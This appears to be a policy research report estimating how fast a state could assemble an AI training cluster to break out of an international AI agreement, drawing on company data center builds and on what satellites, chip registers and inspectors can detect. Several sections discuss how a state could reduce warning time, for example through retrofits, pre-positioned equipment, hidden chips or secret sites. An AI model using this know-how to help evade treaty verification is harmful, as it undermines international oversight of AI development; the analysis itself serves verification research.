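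BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled* reports that the tracking group Data Center Watch counted at least 120 projects that were obstructed or postponed in the first half of the year. The two totals differ partly because the lower one covers only large projects. Both combine delays of some months with outright cancellations, and neither is reported with the number of projects that went ahead, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. In July, Patrizio (2026) warned in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that as much as half of the capacity planned for the year could be late.

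### Why lists of build times look too fast

xAI, Amazon and Oracle have all publicized short build times, either counting from a late start date or not stating one. A company whose site took three years has little reason to publicize that. Build times collected from announcements will therefore come mostly from fast projects and be measured in flattering ways.

Satellite data corrects some of this, but Epoch AI still chooses which sites to follow. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of being completed, so a project that lost its permit before construction would not appear. It also focuses mainly on sites of at least 100 megawatts that opened in 2024 or later.

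Average build times also leave out unfinished sites, which makes gigawatt construction look quicker than it has been. The three sites that passed one gigawatt by early December 2026 took just under two years on average, but that excludes Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus, which are still unfinished. The average will probably be longer a year from now.

Other errors make construction look slower or more likely to fail than it is. Developers sometimes request electricity for "phantom" data centers they have no firm plan to build, as GlobeSt notes, so a count of failed projects may include some that were never serious. Some owners of finished sites paused, changed the design or had no reason to hurry, so their build times overstate how long the work takes at full speed.

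The bias has little effect on a worst-case estimate, because slow and failed projects don't change the fact that someone once built a 100,000-chip cluster in 131 days. But it matters a great deal when estimating how likely another builder would be to match that time.

### China and the Gulf

Evidence from outside the United States is thin, especially for government-led builds. The best-documented Chinese case is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, the subject of a November 2026 study by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI. He estimated its computing capacity at 7% of Colossus II's, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus II, which lowers the share to about 5.5%.

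Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates land clearing at Huawei's Horinger campus to October 2023, after an official ceremony. One building was running by June 2025, another by May 2026 and a third by August 2026. After 34 months the campus had an estimated 81,000 H100e, less than xAI installed in its first 131 days in Memphis.

Analysts had to judge from satellite images whether the buildings were in use, looking for water vapor over the cooling towers, parked cars, and the colored smears left by spinning fans. The number of chips is even less certain. For several buildings, Epoch AI multiplied the reported capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger area. The images also can't show whether Huawei built slowly because construction was difficult or because it had too few chips to fill the halls.

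Epoch AI estimates that Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, needs about two and a half times as much IT power as Colossus II for the same peak computing capacity. A builder using these chips would therefore have to build more power and cooling capacity to reach a given number of H100e.

A campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, was built faster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the first building was ready in July 2025, 463 days after land clearing, and that four buildings with 123,000 H100e were ready by that December. But Epoch AI assumed that fitting out each building took three months after the structure was complete, instead of its usual five. With the usual allowance, the first building would have taken about 520 days, slightly longer than the first seven buildings at New Carlisle. The later buildings at Ulanqab are on track to take about two years each. ByteDance may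 be the user, but Epoch AI labels this speculation.

Estimates of Chinese capacity can also change a lot. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Alibaba's six upgraded buildings at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e. By September, it had lowered the estimate to 32,000, on the assumption that the buildings contain H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

It is hard to say how far the Chinese state directed any of these projects. China has a national data center strategy, which *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) analyzes, and VNET signed its Ulanqab agreement with the municipal government. But supporting a company's campus is very different from ordering a cluster for the government's own use and setting the deadline. A larger test may come from the AI company DeepSeek. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg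 report of a one-gigawatt site at Ulanqab that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, though DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan.

Stargate UAE is the clearest case of a data center project with close ties to a government. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group linked to the ruling family, is building it through its subsidiary Khazna. In October 2025, The National's *Stargate UAE progress* reported that construction was on an accelerated timeline, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on Track for 2026 Launch* gave the third quarter of that year as the target.

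Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates the land clearing to June 9, 2025 and estimates that the first 200 megawatts would be running on December 1, 2026, almost 18 months later. That would be quick for a greenfield build, but Epoch AI's latest detailed image is from November 2025, when the first two buildings were only partly built. It inferred the opening date by comparing them with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year late. Even if the buildings are ready, chip supply could limit the pace, since reported export agreements suggest that G42 or Oracle can acquire only 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

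## Whether a company's build time carries over to a state

In none of the documented builds did a government assemble a cluster for itself against a deadline. The case for applying xAI's record to a state in breach of an agreement therefore rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A company has built a cluster large enough for a frontier model in about four months.
2. A state that already holds the chips doesn't have to wait for them.
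3. It can get a building, power, cooling, network equipment and skilled crews as fast as xAI did.
4. Its procedures are no slower than xAI's.

If all four are true, a state could assemble a cluster in about four months.

How well company build times carry over depends heavily on the state. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford. The sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and an estimated 46% of the world's capacity, which suggests a world total of very roughly 30 million H100e. A state with just 1% of that would have about 300,000 H100e, three times the size of the first Memphis cluster.

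### Whether 100,000 chips are enough

xAI's first Memphis cluster took 131 days, so the doubt about the first premise is whether that cluster was large enough. It was among the largest in the world in 2024, but Colossus II now has almost 15 times its capacity. A state that copied the 2024 cluster would be far behind the companies' current equipment.

It could make up for some of this by training for longer, and it would also benefit from better algorithms. MIRI, whose draft treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and expects newer data to show a faster decline. After two years of threefold declines, a cluster of 100,000 chips could do what would have taken 900,000 at the start. An agreement that also restricted research would presumably slow this, though work that researchers had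 already published would remain available.

The prohibited model may also be much smaller than a frontier model. MIRI pairs a training run of 10²⁶ operations with about 100,000 chips, and a run of 10²⁴ with about 1,000. At 40% of peak speed, either run would take about two weeks. A thousand H100s fit in 16 racks and need about 1.4 megawatts of IT power, less than a fifth of what the old substation at the Memphis factory could supply. Epoch AI estimates that companies can rent hundreds or low thousands of chips with almost no lead time, and Google's cloud service accepts some reservations made only hours or days ahead.

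So four months is a reasonable estimate for a state that wants a training run on the scale of the 2024 and 2025 models. It is far too long if the agreement's limit is 10²⁴ operations, and probably too short if the state wants to match the largest current clusters.

### Chips the state already holds

Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips typically takes about half a year. Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips when it expanded an earlier research cluster. A state that already has the chips avoids this wait, but xAI's 131 days don't include a wait for chips either, so having them only puts the state where xAI was when it started construction.

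Even that may be too generous. xAI's suppliers delivered new racks built to work together, and its hall was designed around them. A state's chips may sit in dozens of buildings, in servers of different generations with different cooling. Crews would have to shut down, disconnect and transport the racks, then fit them to a new network and cooling system. In a run where all the chips work in step, the newer ones would often sit idle until the older ones finished, unless engineers gave the newer ones more work. None of the documented builds consisted mainly of moving installed chips, so there is no record of how long this takes with 100,000 chips.

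Most of the chips would also belong to companies. If the US government could take them over, it would gain a lot of computing power. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that pooling the country's AI chips would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have.

An agreement could itself bring scattered chips together. Scher and colleagues propose that each member move its chips into fewer, declared data centers, where inspectors can watch them. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040, has a similar step. This makes inspection easier, but it also means the chips are already in one place, or a few, if a government later decides to cheat. To guard against their removal, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*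 (2025) proposes that inspectors count the chips and install cameras, which would reveal a removal but could not prevent it.

The state might not need to bring its chips together in one place. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across several distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that an agreement must cover small data centers as well as large ones. If this assumption holds, the time a state needs to assemble a cluster depends mostly on data links and software, and little on construction. But they chose a pessimistic assumption so that their verification plans would still work in a bad case, and they don't present it as an established result. Delays in Meta's network were already much longer between neighboring buildings than within a rack, and they would be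 longer still between cities.

Hidden chips are different because they would not come with a declared data center. In a post about covert projects, a MIRI author guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, but says nobody knows the true number. *Introducing Plan A*, an article about the AI Futures Project's scenario, predicts that 98.5% of existing chips would be traced. The untraced 1.5% of today's world total would be roughly 450,000 H100e, near the top of the MIRI author's range.

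The conclusion depends on where in this range a state falls. With 10,000 H100e, it could exceed 10²⁴ operations in a day and a half, but would need two years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. With 500,000 H100e, the Grok 4-sized run would take two weeks, so if the state still had to build a site for the chips, construction could easily take longer than the training.

### Sanctions and requisition

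xAI could buy or rent from anyone willing to sell, and had experts from many companies on site to help. A state in breach might lose much of this. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and export controls among the responses to a violation, and would go on to disrupt the project if these failed.

However, sanctions start only after someone discovers the breach, and they don't remove equipment that is already in the country. The draft treaty's export controls cover AI chips and the inputs needed to make them. A state could therefore spend years buying turbines, chillers, transformers and optical fiber for ordinary data centers, then use them for a prohibited cluster.

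A stockpile helps only if nothing important is missing from it. In Abilene, a single equipment change could have caused a delay longer than the whole first Memphis build, and several companies had to rearrange the work to avoid most of it. A sanctioned state with the same problem might have no supplier able to help. Engineers with experience of networks this large are even harder to secure in advance than equipment, and Meta, which has many of them, still had to write its own communication library. The United States and China have manufacturers and engineers at home, so sanctions would probably delay them much less than they would delay a mid-sized country that depends on foreign ones.

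States also have powers that xAI lacked. Berg and Ho describe how an American national project could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and, by their account, requisition the means of generating energy. The government invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a similar right to have its orders filled first.

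The cluster in the calculation has 27 million H100e and needs 7.4 gigawatts of power. Expanding the Abilene campus to that size would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity, on top of the power developers had already planned for the site. A 2.2-gigawatt nuclear plant is 128 miles from the campus by road.

A copy of the first Memphis cluster would need about 0.2 gigawatts including cooling, or little more than a thousandth of Texas's capacity. Any large industrial country can spare that much. Delivering the power to one building is much harder. In Abilene, Mortenson took about nine months to get the first transformer of the large new substation running. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which models companies' investment decisions, finds that the time it takes to get power matters more than anything else.

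Requisition could be most useful for getting a building with enough power. xAI had a building but almost no grid power, while Crusoe had a 200-megawatt substation in Abilene but no building. A government could find a large factory with both, such as a metal smelter, and order the owner to shut it down. It would still have to install cooling and probably change the electrical equipment inside, but it would not need dozens of rented turbines. A state with suitable factories might therefore have a powered building ready faster than xAI did.

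Berg and Ho's analysis only partly supports the claim that a state could build a cluster quickly. They assume ample money and political support, and they don't consider a government under sanctions. They also doubt that power plants can be sped up as much as the rest of a cluster, since plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. They do expect government backing to help a great deal. They warn that a war could interrupt the supply of chips, but an interruption would matter less to a state that already had enough of them.

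### Permits and management

Governments have a reputation for building slowly, partly because of their own rules. The White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) warned that federal environmental review and state and local permits could take years for a data center. But a government can waive these rules in an emergency, and the American government has begun to relax them even without one. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) describes a federal plan and an executive order from that year that aim to speed up permits and find federal land for data centers.

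Waiving permits would give a state little speed advantage over the fastest companies, because they barely waited for permits. xAI ran its first turbines without an air permit, and Crusoe got the permit for its Abilene gas plant in six days.

Management is harder to compare. xAI had one owner who could make quick decisions, and it could offer high wages to anyone with the right skills. A government might have to coordinate ministries, utilities, the army and the companies that own the chips. If it wanted secrecy, it could not advertise for electricians or explain to suppliers what an order was for. There is little evidence on how much time coordination and secrecy would add, and the delay could vary a lot between governments. The slower builds in China and the Gulf don't show how long it would be, because companies carried out most of them and may have had few chips or no reason to hurry.

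Berg and Ho note that 16 months is typically considered very impressive for a project like Colossus, which took just over four months. A government that managed its project very well by ordinary standards could therefore still take about four times as long as xAI. Epoch AI suggests that political will and huge upfront spending could shorten lead times, but writes that there is little evidence on how much extra spending shortens them.

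A government could reduce the risk of poor management by preparing while it still complied with the agreement. It could choose a site, finish the designs, draft the emergency orders and train crews on permitted data centers. None of this would count toward assembly time, which starts with the decision to break out. xAI's figure also excludes some preparation, such as the search for a site.

The four premises are therefore most plausible for the United States and China, which have most of the chips, strong domestic suppliers and governments that can take over sites. But these two countries also have the least need to build anything. A smaller state with 100,000 chips might well need a year or more to build a cluster.

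### States that already have large data centers

A state that already has a working training cluster can break out by expelling the inspectors, stopping whatever the chips are doing and loading a training program. On this view, construction records are almost no help in estimating breakout time, because the state did the construction years earlier, legally and in public.

The proposed agreements make this scenario quite likely. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI models, so most chips would stay switched on. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing capacity is in large data centers that governments could declare. Many of these sites were built for training, or for both training and serving users. Abilene, for example, has done both since 2025.

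Experience with rented chips also suggests that installed chips can be switched to new work quickly. Cloud companies regularly hand over hundreds of chips to new customers within days. Starting a run on 100,000 chips is much harder, as Meta's trouble with its communication software shows. But a state that had trained large models on the same site before the agreement would already have solved most of these problems.

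The objection is correct for any state that keeps a former training campus intact. Assembly would probably take such a state days or weeks, so an estimate of four months would be dangerously long. The construction record still matters in three situations.

One is a data center that was never meant for training. Serving users doesn't require 100,000 chips to work in sync, so a builder can save money with a weaker network between the racks. Converting such a site into a training cluster might require adding switches and many thousands of optical links. It would not require new walls or turbines, so the 131 days would be too long an estimate. The 61 days xAI took from the first hardware to 100,000 chips would be closer, though that period also included installing the racks.

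The second is an agreement that requires members to take their clusters apart. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of whether countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers, chips or chip factories. The construction record helps answer this. If a state has to give up its buildings and power equipment but keeps its chips, breakout would take perhaps four months longer for a builder as fast as xAI, and the delay would be greater for a slower one. Removing only the network adds less time. Switching the chips off and checking that they have no power, which the MIRI author mentions as a simple option, adds very little once the inspectors have left.

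The third is an attack. If a state expels inspectors from a known site, every other country knows where its cluster is. The MIRI author expects governments that fear extinction to threaten to destroy such infrastructure, and Plan A deliberately creates "mutually assured compute destruction". A government that took this threat seriously might prefer to build at a second, secret site. After an attack, it might have to rebuild with whatever chips survived. In either case, it would have to build under much worse conditions than xAI did.

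Because large data centers already exist, the record of company build times has little bearing on an open breakout by the United States or China from an intact campus. It is more relevant to hidden chips, to countries that have chips but no large cluster, and to agreements that go further than monitoring.

### Published estimates

The literature on AI agreements doesn't seem to contain an explicit estimate of how long a state would take to assemble a cluster from chips it already has. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists breakout time as an open research question, but warns that it may be very short, even with limited computing power, if AI systems can automate AI research. In that case a state might make dangerous progress without ever needing a large cluster.

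Finke comes closest to an estimate, recommending that a country give four months' notice before it withdraws. Finke assumes that a state outside the agreement would need as long as the fastest company build took, which accepts the third and fourth premises without testing them. That is reasonable for a cautious estimate. A state outside the agreement also may have better access to suppliers than one that has violated it, because it has broken no promise.

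Finke also assumes that the limit is about as much computation as a single American data center contributes to a current frontier run. The shortest planned build time for a gigawatt site was 12 months, so if a run at the limit needed a site that large, the same reasoning would give a notice period of a year. Four months is short for a treaty notice period, at the 28th percentile in a set of 86 international agreements. The four-month figure also assumes that signatories can't foresee or prevent the other state's build-up. If they could do either, they would have more time to react than the notice period alone gives them.

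Gan models the race after a secret advance but leaves out the time needed to assemble a cluster, which matters most when the two countries are closely matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. In the model, an agreement is worth its monitoring costs only if catching up takes at least 6.89 months, so these countries could never start one. If the follower first needed four months to assemble a cluster, it would catch up in about 7.6 months rather than 8.4, because computing power keeps growing during the assembly. An agreement would then be possible at the start, provided that monitors were as likely to notice the assembly as the research that followed.

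The country that kept its promise also needs time to respond. In Gan's main example, cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months if that country can restart its own research immediately, but for only 14.8 months if restarting takes one month and 10.9 if it takes two. If an agreement dismantled both countries' clusters, each country would have to reassemble its clusters before it could break out or respond. With four months of assembly for each, the closely matched leader would have about 3.6 months to act, compared with 4.4 if both had kept their clusters.

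## How much of a build outsiders can see, and when

Other countries have time to respond while a state builds a cluster only if someone notices the work. Warning time runs from the first sign that an outside observer recognizes to the start of training. It is usually shorter than the build time up to that point, because work can begin before anything is visible from outside, and observers may not immediately recognize what they see.

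Epoch AI dates a new road at xAI's first Memphis site to April 24, 2024, 89 days before the first reported training. But Epoch AI launched its public database of such sites only in November 2025, and a new road beside an old factory would have meant little to most people who saw it then. The first clear public sign was the announcement on June 5, which gave 47 days' warning. In Abilene, Crusoe announced its project seven weeks after the land clearing, but that was still 369 days before the first training.

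Other countries can still act after first training, because a large run takes weeks.

### What the signs reveal, and in what order

On open land, the visible work follows a fairly regular order. The Federation of American Scientists lists site clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof and outer walls, then cooling and substations, and finally commissioning. The table shows how long before first operation two of these stages were visible at four sites. It uses first operation because no one has reported a date of first training for Colossus II or Horinger.

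| Site | First work on the ground | Cooling equipment seen in place | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 89 days before | No dated image | First reported training, July 22, 2024 |
| Colossus II | 233 days before | 58 days before | First cluster online, October 19, 2025 |
| Abilene, Building 1 | 417 days before | 24 days before | First reported training, July 22, 2025 |
| Horinger, Building 1 | 612 days before | 107 days before | First signs of operation, June 11, 2025 |

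Good images are infrequent, so crews may have installed the cooling weeks before the dates used here. Even so, the earliest sign an inspector can see, land clearing, is also the weakest evidence of what the builder intends, and the equipment that best identifies an AI data center appears late.

Land clearing shows where a project is and roughly how much ground it will cover, but not how fast it will be built. At the Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, clearing was visible in October 2025, about a month after construction began, according to Cleanview. Seven months into construction, the site still had only foundations. In Abilene, by contrast, Crusoe had finished its first building shell within six months of clearing the land.

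Analysts also need context to recognize cleared land as a data center site. Epoch AI found Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that the company had data centers in the area. Its analysts searched images of the county, noticed a large patch of newly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to ones they already knew from Indiana.

Images taken before a building has a roof can show a lot about it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the foundations may even reveal how many rows of racks the owner plans. Images at this stage can also show that a company's claims are wrong. In April 2025, the developer Khazna reported that the steel structures at the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August.

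Once the roof is on, outsiders can no longer see the work that matters most. Epoch AI judged two buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus structurally complete on February 24, 2025, though one still lacked several cooling towers. The building with its cooling in place showed signs of operation 107 days later. The other took 442 days, and a crane was still over it after a year. Computers can therefore start running anywhere from a few months to more than a year after the shell is finished.

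AI chips give off so much heat that cooling equipment is the best evidence that a building is meant for them. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) describe three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings at Horinger. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, so they concluded that it was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

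The number of chips inside is much harder to estimate from cooling. Cottier and Bye's estimate of 81,000 H100e for Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. If an agreement had limited each site to 100,000 H100e, they could not have told from this estimate whether Horinger complied.

Substations and turbines help outsiders estimate how large a site could become. The Federation of American Scientists found that a third substation at Colossus was about the same size as a neighboring one that supplies roughly 150 megawatts. This suggested that the third would add another 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's published plan.

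A new substation is a poor guide to when training will start. At both Colossus and Abilene, training began before the main new substation was ready, so an inspector who waited for the grid connection would have missed the start. Gas turbines were a more timely sign at Colossus II, where Epoch AI dated the first cluster by when the turbines were connected.

Signs of operation, such as the moving fans and water vapor at Horinger, appear last. In March 2026, fewer cars were parked beside Buildings 3 and 4 in Abilene than beside the first two, which Epoch AI took as a hint that Buildings 3 and 4 were not yet fully running. The Federation of American Scientists gives cars less weight because they show only that staff are probably on site. It considers thermal images more promising, since they record heat from roofs, chillers and substations. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March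 2026 that takes such images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters.

None of these signs distinguishes a training run from serving users. Harack and colleagues write that satellites and other methods that don't need a country's cooperation can reveal its investment in computing and power in broad terms, but give no reliable detail about the computations. A site that already runs permitted work might show no new outward sign when it first starts training.

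### Why a retrofit gives less warning

Outside observers have many chances to notice a greenfield build, because the land clearing, foundations, frame and roof follow one another over about a year. With a retrofit, most of these steps happened long ago. At the first Memphis site, the early outward changes were a road and then, from June 2024, a growing row of turbines. Even the substation may already exist, and Epoch AI notes that the former factory at the planned Stargate site in Lordstown has one.

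Colossus II was also a retrofit, yet the first visible work came 233 days before the cluster went online. How much warning a retrofit gives depends largely on how much power and cooling equipment the builder has to add outdoors. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs a lot of both, so someone already watching the right building should easily see the signs.

Inspectors could improve their chances of spotting a build by preparing a list of large industrial buildings with strong gas or electricity connections. If the Memphis factory had been on such a list, a new road there would at least have been a reason to order more images.

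### States that publish nothing

The American record probably overstates what satellites can do alone, because Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news or company announcements before it buys detailed images. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding an unknown one, because even very large data centers can look too generic to pick out.

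Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 in Epoch AI's data and attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. The largest tenant, ByteDance, is private and files no annual report with American regulators.

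Even the best-documented Chinese case, Horinger, involved some official publicity. Land clearing there followed a public ceremony, and Epoch AI used a local government notice from September 2026 to estimate when the next building would start. There is no comparable record of an AI data center that outsiders found and followed without help from its owner or government.

Some of the gap reflects how hard people have looked. In November 2025, Epoch AI tracked 13 American sites, which covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Thirteen months later, after adding dozens of sites and starting to include other countries, it estimated that it covered 46%. Everlyn and colleagues have now mapped more than 1,000 data centers in China with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, although most were not built for AI.

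Nuclear monitoring offers better evidence on secretive states. In 2021, open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China (Korda, *Eyes in the Sky*, 2026). The same year, analysts estimated that Iran was 18 to 24 months from completing an underground centrifuge hall at Natanz (Defense One, 2021). They could not see the hall, so they tracked the construction workers around it. Outsiders can evidently still gauge progress at a closed site, but in this case they already knew where to look.

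Finding a site may depend on intelligence agencies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, seems to identify suspect locations mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. Activity seen in satellite images can have an innocent explanation, and a government can leave a facility out of its declarations. An AI inspectorate would probably need similar tips. Its member governments would also have sources that Epoch AI lacks, so they could probably find more than the public record shows.

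A state that builds quickly would give outsiders less warning. Everlyn and colleagues write that China routinely delivers 100-megawatt data centers in under 12 months, helped by modular designs and few constraints on power or labor. They don't say what the 12 months include, and the builds at Horinger and Ulanqab were slower. If the 12 months start with land clearing, even an observer who recognized the site on the first day would have less warning than in Abilene.

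### Tracking chips or looking for data centers

Some researchers would rather track chips than look for unknown data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives four reasons. Covert data centers may be difficult to detect. Finding the large sites would not be enough if many small ones could train a model together. Chips are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement regulates. And only a few companies can make advanced chips, so their supply chain is easier to monitor.

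*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reaches a similar view by asking which parts of an agreement would fail first as the limit on computing is lowered. It divides verification into supervising known facilities, tracking newly made chips, and finding undeclared capacity. The first two should remain feasible at low limits, because inspectors can account for each chip individually. Finding undeclared capacity gets much harder, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

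By one estimate, satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The estimate is based on a single analysis, in which a computer program identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. An intelligence agency might well do better.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them, though not necessarily to a location. New chips would be easier to follow than old ones, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and only three companies make the specialized memory they need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search only for chips that were already missing when the agreement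 began. Koopmanschap and Barten do not assess the legal and commercial obstacles to such a system, which could be severe.

Part of the case for satellites is that they can observe a site without anyone's permission. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show chips, but replies that images can independently confirm construction and give a rough idea of capacity. It recommends them as one of several layers of verification, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has its own team of image analysts.

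Few proposals rely on satellite surveillance or chip tracking alone. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and seven include a register of chip locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends monitoring both chips and data centers, but describes chips as probably the more reliable target.

If a state assembles a cluster from chips it already holds, a chip register could give earlier warning than visible construction would. Inspectors might notice that a large number of chips had been removed while nearly all of the assembly time still remained. If the state expels the inspectors, the expulsion is itself a warning that same day.

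If the chips were never registered, other countries would have to rely on signs of construction and on intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect clusters reliably above a certain power, and a copy of the first Memphis cluster would need about 14 times that much. Satellite images could therefore probably reveal it, though perhaps only weeks before training. Inspectors could not use satellite images to enforce the 16 H100e limit in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, so they would depend on chip records and on people willing to report what they know.

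## Estimating assembly time from different starting points

A state that already has 100,000 H100e of chips might need anywhere from days to more than two years to assemble a training cluster, depending mostly on what else it has. The ranges in the table are inferences from company builds, because there is no record of a government doing this. Each range covers the time until 100,000 H100e are usable and assumes a builder about as capable as the companies in the third column.

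| Starting point | Inferred assembly time | Cases behind the range | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running data center with chips installed | A few days to 4 weeks | Anthropic's move into Colossus | The network suits training |
| Empty hall with power and cooling | 2 to 4 months | Colossus from its first rack, Abilene's first building | Racks and network equipment are at hand |
| Building without enough power | 4 to 14 months | Colossus, Colossus II, Zhangbei | The state can get turbines or a grid connection |
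| Open land | 16 to 28 months | Abilene's first building, eight other large sites | Site, design and power source are settled |

The best evidence on how quickly a running data center can be switched to a new use comes from Colossus, xAI's first Memphis site. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would get all of the site's capacity, more than 220,000 GPUs, within the month. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using them by June 1, 26 days later. A state that switched its own site to a prohibited training run would have no contract to negotiate, and could plausibly make the switch in a few days if its engineers had already trained large models there. But if the owner built the site only to serve users, adding the network links needed for training could take up to about two months.

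For an empty hall, assembly time runs from the arrival of the first rack. xAI reached 100,000 chips 61 days after that point. In Abilene, Oracle took three to four months to fill the first building, which Epoch AI estimates holds 127,000 H100e. The upper end of the range is 117 days, which assumes that Oracle's first rack arrived on June 1, 2025. Neither hall was completely ready when the racks began to arrive, so crews might take less than two months in a hall that was ready.

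xAI twice started with a building that had too little electricity. It needed 131 days at Colossus and 233 at Colossus II, where its first cluster was nearly three times as large. The range extends to 14 months because Alibaba took that long to convert existing buildings at Zhangbei, with less power than xAI had at Colossus. A state can hope for the short end only if it has turbines ready to install, since the full grid connection at Colossus took about a year.

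The range for open land runs from 483 days, the time taken for Abilene's first building, to the median of eight other large sites, about half of which took longer. It applies only if the state doesn't have to build an ordinary power plant first. The largest American plants, of 100 to 1,000 megawatts, have taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI.

A state would normally choose the quickest starting point it has. It would build on open land only if it expected other countries to watch or attack its existing sites. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips, are the most likely to have a suitable data center already running.

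### Moved chips, late parts and early planning

These adjustments are rougher than the ranges themselves, particularly for moved chips.

| Starting point | Chips must be moved | An essential part is two months late | Planning began before the breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running data center | Becomes an empty-hall build, plus the move | Usually no effect | Days rather than weeks |
| Empty hall | Adds 2 weeks to 2 months | Adds up to 2 months | Closer to 2 months than 4 |
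| Building without enough power | Adds little | Adds up to 2 months | Range holds; without planning, add about 2 months |
| Open land | Adds nothing | Adds up to 2 months, often less | Range holds; without planning, add 2 to 3 months |

If crews removed racks as quickly as xAI installed them, about 26 a day, emptying the old sites would take 60 days. If an empty hall were ready, they could install the first racks while still disconnecting others, so the move might add only a couple of weeks. It would add the full two months if they had to collect and sort all the chips first. If the new building lacked enough power, crews could move the racks during the site work. xAI spent about 70 days preparing its first Memphis site before any rack arrived, which is long enough to empty the old sites.

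A state might also leave the chips where they are. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were both trained across multiple clusters. This makes it more plausible that a state with several medium-sized clusters could train a model without moving its chips. It is much weaker evidence that a state could do so with chips in scattered server rooms.

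A single delay could realistically last two months, since Buildings 3 and 4 in Abilene took about that long to start running after they looked complete from above. A late part matters more when other work is waiting for it. In a project that starts with an empty hall, late network switches would hold up work from the start, because the chips can't train together without them. In one that starts on open land, the switches could arrive two months late without delaying anything, as long as crews were still putting up the walls.

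When some parts arrive late, the cluster can still run at reduced capacity. The change of cooling equipment at Colossus in autumn 2025 seems to have reduced the site's capacity by a quarter for 51 days, which would delay a training run by only about 12 days.

The ranges for buildings and open land start at the first work on the ground, so they leave out most of the planning. Seven weeks passed between xAI's first known contact with Memphis and the first road on the site. In Abilene, the design team met two to three months before crews cleared the land. A state that had planned nothing would need a similar amount of extra time.

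Preparation saves far more time if it gives the state a better starting point. For example, a state could lawfully build an ordinary data center, with power and cooling, and leave one hall empty. This would cut its assembly time from 16 months or more to between two and four months.

### Fewer chips or a shorter run

A smaller cluster is usually quicker to assemble but needs longer to train the same model. The training time is

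T = C / (N × p × u)

where C is the total number of operations in the run, N the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and u the share of that peak the chips achieve. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% use:

T = 5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

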